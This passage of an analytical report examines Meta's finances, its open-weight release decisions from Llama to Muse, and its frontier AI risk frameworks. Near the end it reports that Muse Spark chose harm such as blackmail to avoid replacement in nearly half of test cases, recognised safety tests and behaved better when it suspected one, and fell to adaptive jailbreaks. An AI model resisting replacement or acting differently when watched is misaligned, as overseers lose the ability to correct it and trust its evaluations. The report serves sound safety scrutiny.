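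The word "must" applies only if Meta keeps to its spending plans. If investors had refused to buy, Meta would have had to build fewer data centers, but Facebook and Instagram would have gone on making money. A start-up in the same position could go out of business. The terms of the sale also suggest that Meta was in no great hurry for the cash, as a company about to run out of money would be. It priced $25 billion of ordinary shares in late October, but it will receive the cash only when its agreements with two banks settle, which could be as late as November 2027, about a year later, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026).

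Part of the reason for the new shares was unrelated to AI. California voters were about to decide on a wealth tax, and Meta feared that Mark Zuckerberg would have to sell voting shares to pay it. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) explains that he could sell the new shares instead and keep his votes. Gerut's *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (2026) reports that Meta could already have raised about $700 billion by selling shares without ending his majority control.

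A shortage of money can still hurt safety work when Meta chose the spending that caused it. Meta can't easily recover what it has committed to signed contracts and half-built data centers, so past choices limit what it can spend now. A safety team that has to save money is just as constrained if the chief executive chose that spending. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026, in the same quarter that its research and development spending rose 67% from a year earlier. If safety staff were among those who left, the cause would be Meta's priorities more than a lack of money, since it had the money and spent it on something else.

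The studies of other industries help only a little here, because the best of them looked at changes in cash that the companies had not chosen. They did not measure what happens when a profitable company spends its own surplus. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery suggests that a rich company's budget cuts can be deadly, but we can't tell from one accident how common this is.

### What investors wanted

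Meta's shareholders were unhappy about AI spending well before the cash ran out. On October 29, 2025, the company reported quarterly revenue of $51.2 billion, about $1.8 billion more than analysts had expected. In its results for that quarter (2025), Meta also warned that capital expenditure would grow by notably more in 2026 than in 2025. Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta revenue soars, but so do AI expenses* that the shares fell 8% in after-hours trading, to about $683.

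The spending plan was probably not the only cause. Meta announced a one-time tax charge of almost $16 billion on the same day, which cut its net income by 83%. But investors had little reason to mind the charge much, because it involved no cash and Meta expected the new law that caused it to reduce its future taxes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its own spending forecast that evening, and its shares rose 5%, so investors didn't object to AI spending as such. Alphabet rents out computing power through a cloud business whose revenue had just grown 34%, while Meta had no comparable business to pay for its data centers.

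Analysts were less worried than shareholders, according to *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). One analyst, Debra Aho Williamson of Sonata Insights, thought the attention to Meta's spending was completely warranted, but she also thought 26% revenue growth showed that AI was already improving the company's advertising.

Zuckerberg did not give way. Three months later, Meta forecast that its capital expenditure would rise by at least 59% in 2026, and it then increased the forecast. Zuckerberg controls 60.6% of the votes, so shareholders who disliked the plan could do little except sell. He overrode his investors on the biggest financial question of the year, so it is hard to believe that they forced him to shorten a safety test. This counts against the explanation that blames weak safety on what companies owe their investors.

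Shareholders may have had more influence over the timing of products than over the size of the budget. If Meta wouldn't spend less, it had to show that the spending would pay off, and new models were the obvious way to do that. Melissa Otto, an S&P Global analyst, wrote in a note quoted in Gerut's report on the October 2026 results that investors still wanted clarity about how the money would turn into returns. Meta's shares rose after those results, then fell 5.4% during the next day's trading, according to Associated Press figures that EconoTimes relayed.

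The share price also affects how Meta pays its staff. Meta recorded $7.7 billion in share-based pay in the second quarter of 2026, and if the price falls, it must give employees more shares to provide the same value. The share sale gave Meta another reason to want a high price. When it was buying back its own shares, a lower price let it buy more for the same money. Investor pressure should therefore be a more plausible cause of Meta's decisions from October 2026 onward, but most of the conduct that people criticize came earlier.

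### What a safety staff would cost

Suppose Meta employed 500 people to work on AI safety, at a full cost of $1 million each. These are assumed figures, chosen to be generous, and they come to $500 million a year. Meta spent $21.66 billion on research and development in the second quarter of 2026, so:

research and development at an annual rate = 4 × $21.66 billion ≈ $86.6 billion

safety staff as a share of it = $0.5 billion ÷ $86.6 billion ≈ 0.6%

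Meta's research and development spending covers much besides AI models, including headsets and software for its social networks. If only a quarter of it went to AI models, the safety staff would still cost 2.3% of that quarter. Meta's operations bring in $500 million about every day and a half. The money Meta spent on buybacks in the first half of 2025 would have paid these 500 people for more than 45 years.

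Even in the tight second quarter of 2026, the staff would have cost $125 million and left free cash flow at about $660 million. Meta's October forecast for its 2026 capital expenditure was $135 billion to $145 billion, and the $10 billion gap between those figures is 20 times the yearly cost of the staff. A start-up with $600 million in the bank could pay the same people for a little over a year if it did nothing else. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a start-up would need fewer people, but it shows why a lack of money is a believable excuse for a start-up and not for Meta.

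Safety work requires computing power to test models as well as salaries, and salaries may not be the largest cost. If Meta set aside for safety work 2% of the equipment and buildings it planned to pay for in 2026, that share would be worth about $2.8 billion. Meta was buying the equipment anyway, so it would not need extra cash, but other teams would lose the capacity. In October 2025, Meta reported that its computing needs had grown beyond what it had expected three months before. Its safety researchers could therefore have been short of computing power while the company was rich.

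The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Meta's apps earned only $1.0 billion from sources other than advertising in the second quarter of 2026. Even if all of that had depended on a new AI model, a two-month delay would have cost less than $0.7 billion in sales. The cost could be higher because AI also helps Meta sell advertising, but the company has not disclosed how much of its growth comes from this. Meta could easily afford to wait, but delay becomes more expensive as it builds more. Its data centers and other assets lost $6.4 billion in value through depreciation and amortization in that quarter, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, and servers keep losing value while a finished model waits for tests. Meta's position resembles that of the metal mines that became more dangerous when the price of their own metal rose.

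### What the accounts leave out

Meta's results contain no figure for AI safety spending. They divide costs into cost of revenue, research and development, marketing and sales, and general and administrative expenses. Safety researchers' pay probably falls under research and development, along with tens of billions of dollars of other spending. Meta reports separate profits and losses for Reality Labs, its headset and smart glasses division, but not for its AI models. Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether Meta spent $50 million or $5 billion on AI safety, or whether the amount rose or fell as free cash flow shrank.

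A published figure for safety spending would be of little use unless Meta also explained what it included. The company could count spending on people who remove illegal posts from Facebook, engineers who protect user accounts, or lawyers who deal with regulators, and report a very large sum without testing any model for dangerous abilities. Two companies could also spend the same amount and behave quite differently if one let its testers postpone a release and the other did not.

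Meta's accounts also cover the whole company, while a safety team can only spend the budget it is given. Meta can't claim that it was unable to afford safety work, but its safety team could still have had too few people, too little computing power or too little time. To find evidence of that, we have to look at what Meta released and how it tested those releases.

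## The release record from Llama to Muse

Meta gave away its Llama models from 2023 to 2025 but kept the first Muse model closed in April 2026. It has since published the weights of some Muse models, but not of the most capable one. Meta had plenty of spare cash during two of the biggest releases, Llama 3.1 in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, so a shortage of money can't explain any lack of testing.

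A company that keeps a model on its own servers can correct a mistake by adding a filter, banning a user or withdrawing the model. A company can't do this to downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and anyone with a copy can remove the safety training for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models.

### How Meta tested the Llama models

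Meta announced its first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, in February 2023. It offered the weights to academic researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. In its paper on the model, Meta reported results for bias, toxic language and false statements, but none on whether LLaMA could help someone commit a crime. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have expected the leak, given how little it had done to protect the model, and asked how it had assessed the risks before the release.

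After the accidental leak, Meta deliberately let anyone download its next model, Llama 2, in July 2023, and let all but the largest companies use it commercially. It had tested this model much more than the previous one. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, had tried to provoke harmful answers. Some asked for help with weapons, and Meta reported, without giving figures, that they had found only marginal problems. It then published one version of Llama 2 with safety training and one without, so someone who wanted a model that would not refuse didn't need to remove the safeguards.

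Meta's most serious published tests came with its largest Llama model, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024. They measured uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes two experiments. In one, 62 employees, half of them experienced in hacking, attempted a simulated cyberattack, first with only the internet and then with the model as well. In the other, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and others with the model as well, and experts scored the plans. Meta found no significant uplift in either experiment.

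Experiments this small can miss a modest effect, and writing a plan is much easier than making a weapon. But the experiments compared the model with what people could do without it, and Meta published enough detail for outsiders to criticize the design. They were also cheap. Even if the 62 employees had each given up a whole week, at the generous full cost of $1 million a year used in the staffing estimate above, their time would have cost about $1.2 million. Meta's operations brought in that much every seven minutes in 2024.

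In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's license prohibited military use, and Meta called this use unauthorized, but it had no way to stop it. It also said a single outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing so much in its own AI. Meta was probably right that the harm was small, because Chinese labs soon published strong models of their own. The case still shows that a license does little to stop a user whom nobody can sue. A few days after the report, Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies and their contractors.

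Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and published much less about their risks. The model card, a short document that accompanies a model, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child safety among the areas Meta had tested, but gave no scores for them. Meta also published no research paper like the one for Llama 3. Its figures on the models' capabilities were misleading. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta later admitted it had obtained some scores with specialized versions it never released.

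Meta may have tested Llama 4 for dangerous abilities as carefully as it tested Llama 3.1 and kept the results to itself. Outsiders can't tell, and the weights are already public. Lack of money probably doesn't explain the silence, because writing up results costs very little. Hurry is a more plausible explanation. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had published a strong open-weight model in January, and Llama 4 was a disappointment. Zuckerberg later said in an interview that with Llama 4 Meta was "off the trajectory that we needed to be on," according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. But he was talking about the model's quality, and nobody has published evidence that Meta cut a safety test short to release it sooner.

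### The case for open weights and the case against

Whether these releases count against Meta depends on whether publishing weights is dangerous in itself, and informed people disagree about that.

Supporters of open release argue that it helps outside research. Scientists need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and closed developers rarely share them. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to discover a weakness in safety training that also affected ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The companies learned of a flaw they might otherwise have missed, but the flaw also became public.

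Open weights also let a hospital run a model without sending patients' records to a technology company, and the developer can't raise the price or shut the model down. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that this 816-billion-parameter model can run on two Apple desktop computers. The same privacy would protect a criminal running the model, since Meta could not see what either user was doing.

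Zuckerberg's own argument is about power. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking. One person with a superhuman hacking tool could break into almost anything, while a whole society with such tools would find and repair its weak points. As a recent example, he says that companies dealing with security incidents, such as Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had relied on widely available open models to patch their systems.

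This works best where the same ability is about equally useful for attack and defense. Software arguably meets that condition if defenders install fixes before attackers strike. Biology is a harder case, because being able to design a virus doesn't protect anyone from one, and vaccines take time to test and distribute. Zuckerberg treats biological risk separately, noting that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would put more effort into controlling dangerous materials and speeding up cures, and he says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. Controls on materials could help whether or not the weights are public, but a developer can't change its strategy for a model it has already published.

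Probably the most important argument is that only added risk should count. If a person can already find the same dangerous information in a library or get it from another model, keeping one more model closed protects nobody. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They found that most research on the misuse of open models had not compared them with these other sources, so it could show neither how much danger the models added nor that they were safe. In the same year, a review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to monitor them.

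Meta's newer *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that without safeguards Muse Spark would be "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially help an attacker. Meta also ran some of the same tests on three unnamed open-weight models. The most capable of these came close to Muse Spark or beat it on two of the three sets of tests.

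| Practical steps toward an attack | Muse Spark | Best of the three open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

Both supporters and opponents of open release can cite these figures. Supporters can say that publishing Muse Spark would have added little biological risk, since a model that anyone could download had already scored higher. Opponents can reply that if Muse Spark is high risk without safeguards, the other model probably is too, and nobody can take it back.

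Judging every release against what is already available also lets small increases add up. Suppose five companies in turn each publish a model that scores five points higher than the best open model before it. Each can truthfully say it added only a little, but together they have raised the score by 25 points. A developer that relies on this argument should also have to state the absolute level of danger at which it would stop.

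On balance, the evidence does not show that releasing the Llama weights was reckless in itself. Nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to a Llama model, but this is limited reassurance because it is hard to connect a harm to the model that contributed to it. It is fairer to judge Meta by what it tested and published before each release. Meta did fairly well on this with Llama 3.1 and badly with Llama 4.

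### Whether advertising money paid for openness

In July 2024, Zuckerberg explained why Meta could give Llama away. Meta's business did not rely on selling access to models, he wrote, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for closed developers. He also wanted Meta never to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. He thought Meta would lose little by sharing. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes him as saying that, in such a competitive field, publishing any given model "isn't giving away a massive advantage."

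Organizations poorer than Meta have also released model weights for free, so doing so doesn't require large advertising profits. EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, released a large model in 2022 using donated computing power, a year before LLaMA. Mistral, a Paris start-up funded by investors, published its first model in September 2023, when it was less than six months old. The Chinese start-up Moonshot has also published its models while raising money from investors. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that models from Moonshot and DeepSeek have come uncomfortably close to the best American ones. Google, which is also rich, generally keeps its most advanced models closed.

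A company's sales of model access explain this pattern better than its wealth does. The main cost of publishing a model is the money that customers would otherwise have paid to use it. If free copies took away 30% of those sales, a company that sells $5 billion of access a year would lose $1.5 billion. A start-up that sells $2 million would lose only $600,000, and it might gain more than that from the attention of developers and investors. In 2024 Meta was rich from advertising but, like an unknown start-up, had almost no such sales to lose.

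Mistral's later behavior supports this explanation. When it launched a flagship model to sell to businesses, in February 2024, it kept that one closed.

Advertising revenue paid for the large models that Meta gave away. Meta used more than 16,000 of Nvidia's best chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, and few start-ups could have spent so much on a model that would bring in no direct sales. Advertising also lets Meta charge less for the models it now sells, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out, while rivals have to rely on fees and subscriptions.

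Open release is a poor test of the financial-pressure hypothesis because rich and poor developers have both published weights, whether publishing them is careless or generous. Meta's decision to publish Llama is better evidence about its business model than about its wealth.

### The Muse models, closed and open

Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, 2026. People could use it through Meta's assistant, but only a few chosen partners could build on it, in a private trial. Kahn noted that this made it harder to get than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Six more releases followed in about six months. Tenten, a site for developers, lists the dates of the early ones.

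| Date in 2026 | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Kept them closed |
| July 9 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kept them closed |
| August 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Kept them closed at first |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer, a small model | Published them under a standard free license |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Had not decided whether to publish them |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder, its most capable series | Did not say whether it would publish them |
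| October 15 | Muse Spark Open, based on version 1.2 | Published them, with some commercial limits |

Meta's report on the first Muse Spark is more than 150 pages long and far more detailed than anything Meta published about Llama 4. It is dated April 28, almost three weeks after the launch. Releasing the report after the model is less worrying when the model is closed, because Meta could still have changed or withdrawn Muse Spark if an outside reader had found a serious problem.

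Many of the protections described in that report depend on Meta keeping control of the model. Muse Spark refused 98% of dangerous biology requests in one test, but Meta ran that test on its own assistant, with all the safeguards of the finished product. Meta also used systems that monitor for repeated attempts to misuse the model, which would not cover someone running a downloaded copy. It did not test whether someone could retrain Muse Spark to be harmful, reasoning that users would not have the weights. That was reasonable for a closed model, but the first report therefore could not justify releasing the weights.

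Muse Glimmer, the first Muse model Meta released with open weights, is small enough to run on a laptop. According to Verdict, Meta told the press that it had assessed Glimmer for open-weight release in all relevant risk categories. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the model's license as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old."

Muse Spark Open was a much bigger step. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the same model Meta had been selling since August. Meta said it had given the open version extra safety training and that the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework. It put detailed results in the model card but, as in April, released the model before the full evaluation report. This time, it could not withdraw the model. Meta called the safeguards strong in its announcement but did not mention whether they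 would survive retraining by a user, which is the main question for an open model.

### Safety, competition or revenue

In July 2025, before any Muse model existed, Zuckerberg gave a safety reason for closing some models. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. TechCrunch's *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* (2025) reported this change of position. Meta was still buying back its shares that summer, so a shortage of cash did not cause the change. The later finding that Muse Spark was high risk without safeguards suggests that his worry was sound.

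But Meta did not rely on that finding when it explained itself. At the April 2026 launch, it said it hoped to open future versions, and Zuckerberg promised new open models in the Muse family, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In the August essay, he wrote that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running," which makes it sound as though Meta had paused them to get organized. He planned to publish more weights even though one of Meta's models had hacked another company days before the essay came out, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

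Meta's choice of which model to open is also hard to explain by concern for safety. Muse Spark 1.2, the model it opened, is more capable than the first Muse Spark, which Meta had judged too dangerous to deploy without safeguards. Meta may have found a way to keep the safeguards working in an open model, or it may have decided that rival open models had made the extra risk small. Either would be a respectable reason, and the promised report should show which it was.

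Competition fits the timing better. Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that companies copy each other's advances within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable." Meta kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed for 71 days and published it three days after launching the stronger Muse Wonder. The timing may be a coincidence, and Meta presumably spent part of the delay on the extra safety training. But Meta had two newer models by the time it published this one, and its rivals had less to learn from it.

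Competition also gave Meta a reason to release a model openly. Chinese open models were gaining users, and Zuckerberg wanted American ones to be the best in the world. According to Nolan, Meta was also trying to regain momentum after recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and to reassure investors that it could still compete. A company that is behind can win developers by giving away what the leaders sell. This form of racing leads to more open weights, while the wish to protect a lead leads to fewer. Competition can therefore explain almost any release unless we also ask whether the model was ahead of its rivals at the time.

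The revenue explanation makes a clearer prediction. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta could afford to publish models because it did not sell access to them. By the summer of 2026 it did sell access, so by his reasoning free copies would cost it money. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* reports a standard price of $1.25 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and a price of $0.10 for developers who let Meta train future models on their data. Keeping the model closed therefore brought Meta fees and, from some developers, training data, which it would not get from copies run on other people's computers.

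*Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta was also selling subscriptions to its Muse agent for $20 or $100 a month, and that it needed such income to justify its capital spending. Zuckerberg's August essay mentions charging only briefly, when he promises the lowest possible price to people who pay for more computing power. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* notes that the essay leaves out advertising, which funds everything else Meta does.

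The licenses also fit the revenue explanation. Meta put almost no conditions on Glimmer, which few businesses would have paid much for, but it limited commercial use of Muse Spark Open, which competes with models Meta sells. That limit protects income but would hardly stop a terrorist, so safety can't be the main reason for it.

Revenue explains the first closed release less well, because Muse Spark was not on general sale in April 2026 and Meta could only hope to earn from it later. The fees were also small for a company of Meta's size, although Meta may have cared less about them than about convincing investors that AI would be profitable.

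Regulation gives Meta another reason to think about licenses. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, explains that the European Union's AI Act exempts genuinely free and open models from some paperwork. Muse Spark Open may not qualify because of its commercial limits, so the exemption probably mattered less to Meta than sales.

The releases suggest that revenue and competition decided which models Meta opened and when, while safety affected how it prepared them. Muse Wonder should provide a better test. The testing company Vals ranks it first on cybersecurity tasks, according to Forlini, so its weights would be unusually useful to both hackers and defenders. If Meta publishes the weights soon after a better model replaces Muse Wonder, the timing will again look commercial. If Meta still keeps them closed once the model has stopped earning much, safety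 will be the more likely reason.

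## Meta's published risk frameworks and model safety reports

Meta published its first frontier-risk framework in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. The newer version covers more risks and takes effect at a lower level of danger. Meta had promised to stop developing its most dangerous models, but the new version allows it to continue with safeguards. In both versions, Meta's executives decide how dangerous a model is and whether to release it.

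### The 2025 framework, step by step

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Meta and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. They agreed to publish their rules by the next summit, in Paris. Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on February 3, a week before that summit opened.

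Meta first chose six disasters it wanted to prevent, three involving cyberattacks or scams and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each one, it then wrote at least one threat scenario, a short description of how attackers might use a model to help cause the disaster. In one scenario, a small group with little expertise learns to carry out complex chemical or biological work.

Suppose Meta is training a model that has become good at chemistry. Meta first checks whether the model has the abilities that such a group would need, such as expert knowledge of the relevant specialty. If it doesn't, training continues. If it does, Meta runs deeper tests, which may include an experiment on uplift. The results put the model at one of three levels:

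- **Moderate.** The model gives no significant uplift, and Meta can release it.
- **High.** The model helps significantly but does not make the scenario possible. Meta keeps it within a core research team and tries to reduce the risk to moderate.
- **Critical.** The model makes the scenario possible, and Meta can't reduce the risk enough for the release it has in mind. Meta stops developing it.

Meta had a way around its promise to stop. It would pause and check whether other obstacles could still keep the attackers from causing the disaster. If so, Meta would add those obstacles to the framework as new threat scenarios and test again, and the model could then move down to "high." This was not unreasonable, since an attack can fail at many points, but it allowed Meta to change the criteria after a model had failed them.

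Reviewers from several departments would examine the remaining risk. A "leadership team," whose members Meta did not name, would then approve the release or ask for more tests or safeguards.

### Why critics called it thin

The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but criticized "concerning omissions and ambiguities." A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, complained that Meta gave no details of how it assessed risk. It also predicted that more companies would publish similar documents that week to appear to be keeping their Seoul promises.

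The text supports these complaints. Meta left out the risk that people could lose control of an AI system, and mentioned deception by a model only as something that might spoil a test. It also left out large-scale manipulation of people, an obvious risk for a company that owns social networks. METR, a testing nonprofit, lists that risk in its *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample document based mainly on a draft of the European Union's code of practice. Meta considered only disasters with immediate or irreversible effects, which excluded harms that build up slowly but can be repaired.

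The critical level was very hard to reach. A model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta defined to mean that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Suppose Meta and a rival each had a model that could guide an amateur through a chemical attack. Neither model would be critical, because the amateur could use the other one. Meta's model might not even be high risk, because Meta defined uplift relative to what people could already do with existing AI models. Meta therefore became less likely to have to stop as other companies' models became more dangerous.

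Meta named only one test, its own CyberSecEval, and gave no score at which a model would move from one level to the next. It argued that the science was not ready for fixed numbers. That was fair in early 2025, but without them nobody outside the company could tell when a model had reached the next level. Meta promised to involve outside experts "where appropriate," but gave none of them the power to delay a release. It also did not promise to publish the level it assigned to each model.

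Meta's framework was unclear about which models it covered. Its introduction included models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but its glossary included only models that exceed them. Llama 4, released two months after the framework, did not lead the industry, so the framework may not have applied to it under the glossary's definition.

A lack of money can't explain any of this, because Meta had plenty at the time and a more thorough document would have cost almost nothing.

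### What changed in April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, has the same three levels, but with different definitions and responses.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: definition | The model would make possible a scenario that could not happen without it, and Meta can't reduce the risk enough for the planned release | Developing the model further could contribute substantially to a scenario, or releasing it could make one possible and Meta can't reduce the risk enough |
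| Critical: response | Stop development | Develop only if the risks are acceptable, and deploy only if tested safeguards reduce them to moderate |
| High: definition | The model gives significant uplift but does not make any scenario possible | Releasing the model could contribute substantially to a scenario |
| High: response | Do not release, and reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy once tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
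| Moderate | No significant uplift: release | No substantial contribution: deploy |

The new definitions are stricter. A model contributes substantially if it is "a material factor," and several companies' models can all be material factors in the same attack. When choosing which disasters to cover in 2025, Meta counted only those that attackers could not already cause with existing tools, which might have included other companies' AI. In 2026, Meta instead considers what attackers could do without general-purpose AI. This partly answers the worry that each company can excuse a small increase in danger by pointing to the previous company's. But Meta's definition of an uplift study still gives the comparison group access to existing AI models.

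Meta promised in Seoul to stop work if risks were too high, but it no longer says plainly that it will, although its condition for continuing is arguably tougher than before. In the table of responses, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations," and Meta may continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels," a phrase it leaves undefined. Outsiders have a better chance of finding out whether a company has stopped work than whether it considers a risk acceptable. In the text below the table, however, Meta says it will continue only after it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate. In 2025, it could resume as soon as it had "identified" adequate safeguards. Meta has also removed the procedure for moving a critical model down a level by adding new scenarios.

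Meta relaxed its security rules between the 2025 and 2026 versions of its framework. In 2025, only a small number of experts could have access to a model at the critical risk level. In 2026, Meta instead promises "heightened access controls" and explains that very strict limits would prevent the wider team from working on the model. In both versions, Meta promises to protect a critical model from theft only as far as this is "commercially practicable," but oddly it attaches no such condition to the less dangerous high level. Meta could afford almost any security measure, but it might still call one impracticable if it delayed a product.

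The main addition is loss of control, which Meta defines as people being unable to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and having no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta concentrates its defenses on testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards. Its scenarios include AI research that moves too fast for the testers, a model that behaves differently when it is being tested, and a model that evades or disables its monitors. Meta lists other dangers, such as a model copying itself to another computer, as subjects for more research, but still leaves out large-scale manipulation.

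Meta also made the rules harder to avoid. They now apply to any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and to any model likely to be more capable than Meta's existing ones in a risk area, even if other companies' models are ahead. Meta promises a safety report for each of these models it releases and gives some example scores, but it still has no fixed set of tests.

The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk now make the decisions, and either can approve a release. The director reports to the chief AI officer, who at the time was Alexandr Wang, the head of the lab that builds the models. The person under most pressure to release a model could therefore also declare it safe. Meta promises that the director will have enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" safety work. This is the closest Meta comes to a public commitment on safety spending,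 but it gives no amount.

### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* applied the new rules to the company's new model. The most worrying results concerned chemical and biological weapons. Muse Spark did much better than human experts on practical problems in virology. Meta and Faculty, an AI consultancy, also wrote 44 tasks based on the obstacles that usually stop attackers, such as making a chemical agent or avoiding detection. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and an answer that earned at least half the points counted as possibly useful to an attacker. Muse Spark reached that mark on at least half the tasks in each of the three groups, the same measure used in the earlier comparison with open-weight models.

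These scores are rough. Meta found that experts disagreed about what should count as a fatal mistake in an answer, and it marked the answers with an open-weight model that it was also testing. The models also had no internet access or other tools, which probably made them look less dangerous than they would be in real use. Meta still relied on these scores when it rated Muse Spark high risk before safeguards.

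In a test called BioTIER, Meta's assistant refused 98% of dangerous biology requests with its safeguards on, compared with about 95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It refused 87% of the virology questions that specialists thought a model should not answer, compared with 48% for Claude and 9% for GPT-5.4. Meta lowered its risk rating to "moderate or lower" based on these safeguards and others that it kept secret.

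Meta's framework requires it to consider skilled attackers who use the best available tricks, but its biology and chemistry refusal tests used only fixed tricks, such as putting a dangerous question inside a poem. Meta left attacks that adapt to the model's answers for later. In a separate test of banned requests in general, an automated attacker that adapted over several messages succeeded 45% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 32% against Claude and 38% against GPT-5.4. Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help create new kinds of biological weapons, one of the disasters in its framework, though it believed the risk might be similar.

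For the other two risk areas, Meta rated Muse Spark "moderate or lower" even without safeguards. In cybersecurity, the model solved 70% of isolated hacking problems but completed none of ten attacks on a whole network. The next table compares some of Muse Spark's results with limits Meta gives in the framework or the report.

| Test | What it measures | Meta's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | Refusing dangerous biology requests | At least 80% | 98% |
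| MASK | Staying honest under pressure | At least 40% | 89% |
| Agentic Misalignment | Doing harm to protect its goal or avoid replacement | At most 50% | 48% |
| SHADE-Arena | Finishing a normal task and a secret harmful one without being caught | Below 60% | 9% |
| MLE-bench | Winning medals in machine learning contests | Below 60% | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, hard tasks | Solving long programming problems | Below about 50% | 43% |

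Some of these limits are very generous. A model could stay within Meta's limit for SHADE-Arena even if it succeeded more than half the time at completing a secret harmful task while a monitor watched. None of the four leading models that Meta tested succeeded even 10% of the time.

The Agentic Misalignment result is the most troubling. In this test, a model runs a fictional company's email and learns that the company will replace it or change its goals. It can protect itself only by doing harm, such as blackmail. Muse Spark did harm in 47.7% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. With the margin of error, Muse Spark's true rate could be as high as 52.5%, which is over the limit. Meta published that limit on April 7, the day before it launched the model, so it probably already knew the score or something close to it. Meta may have chosen the number honestly and much earlier,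 but a limit announced after testing is weak evidence that the limit would ever have stopped a release.

Meta discounted this result because its assistant could not yet take such actions on a user's behalf. Researchers at the University of Maryland got a more favorable result with a different test, PropensityBench. According to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, Muse Spark was less inclined to choose harmful actions than other leading models. The two results are hard to reconcile, so a company's choice of test for its official limit matters a great deal.

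### A model that notices tests

Meta let Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deceptive behavior in AI, test Muse Spark before launch. Apollo found that the model recognized tests more often than any other it had examined. Muse Spark's written reasoning called situations "alignment tests," sometimes named Apollo, and included statements that it should behave well because it was being evaluated. Its good behavior in safety tests may therefore not show how it behaves outside them.

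Meta investigated by comparing the model's behavior when it voiced suspicion with its behavior when it didn't. It found a clear difference in three of its tests. In one, the right response was to admit that a question had no good answer. Muse Spark did this 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% when it did not. It voiced suspicion in only 100 of 1,178 cases, so this raised its overall score by just two percentage points or so. But a model can notice a test without mentioning it, so the true effect could be larger. (Meta's report is also inconsistent about the total number of tests compared, giving 20 in some places and 10 in another.)

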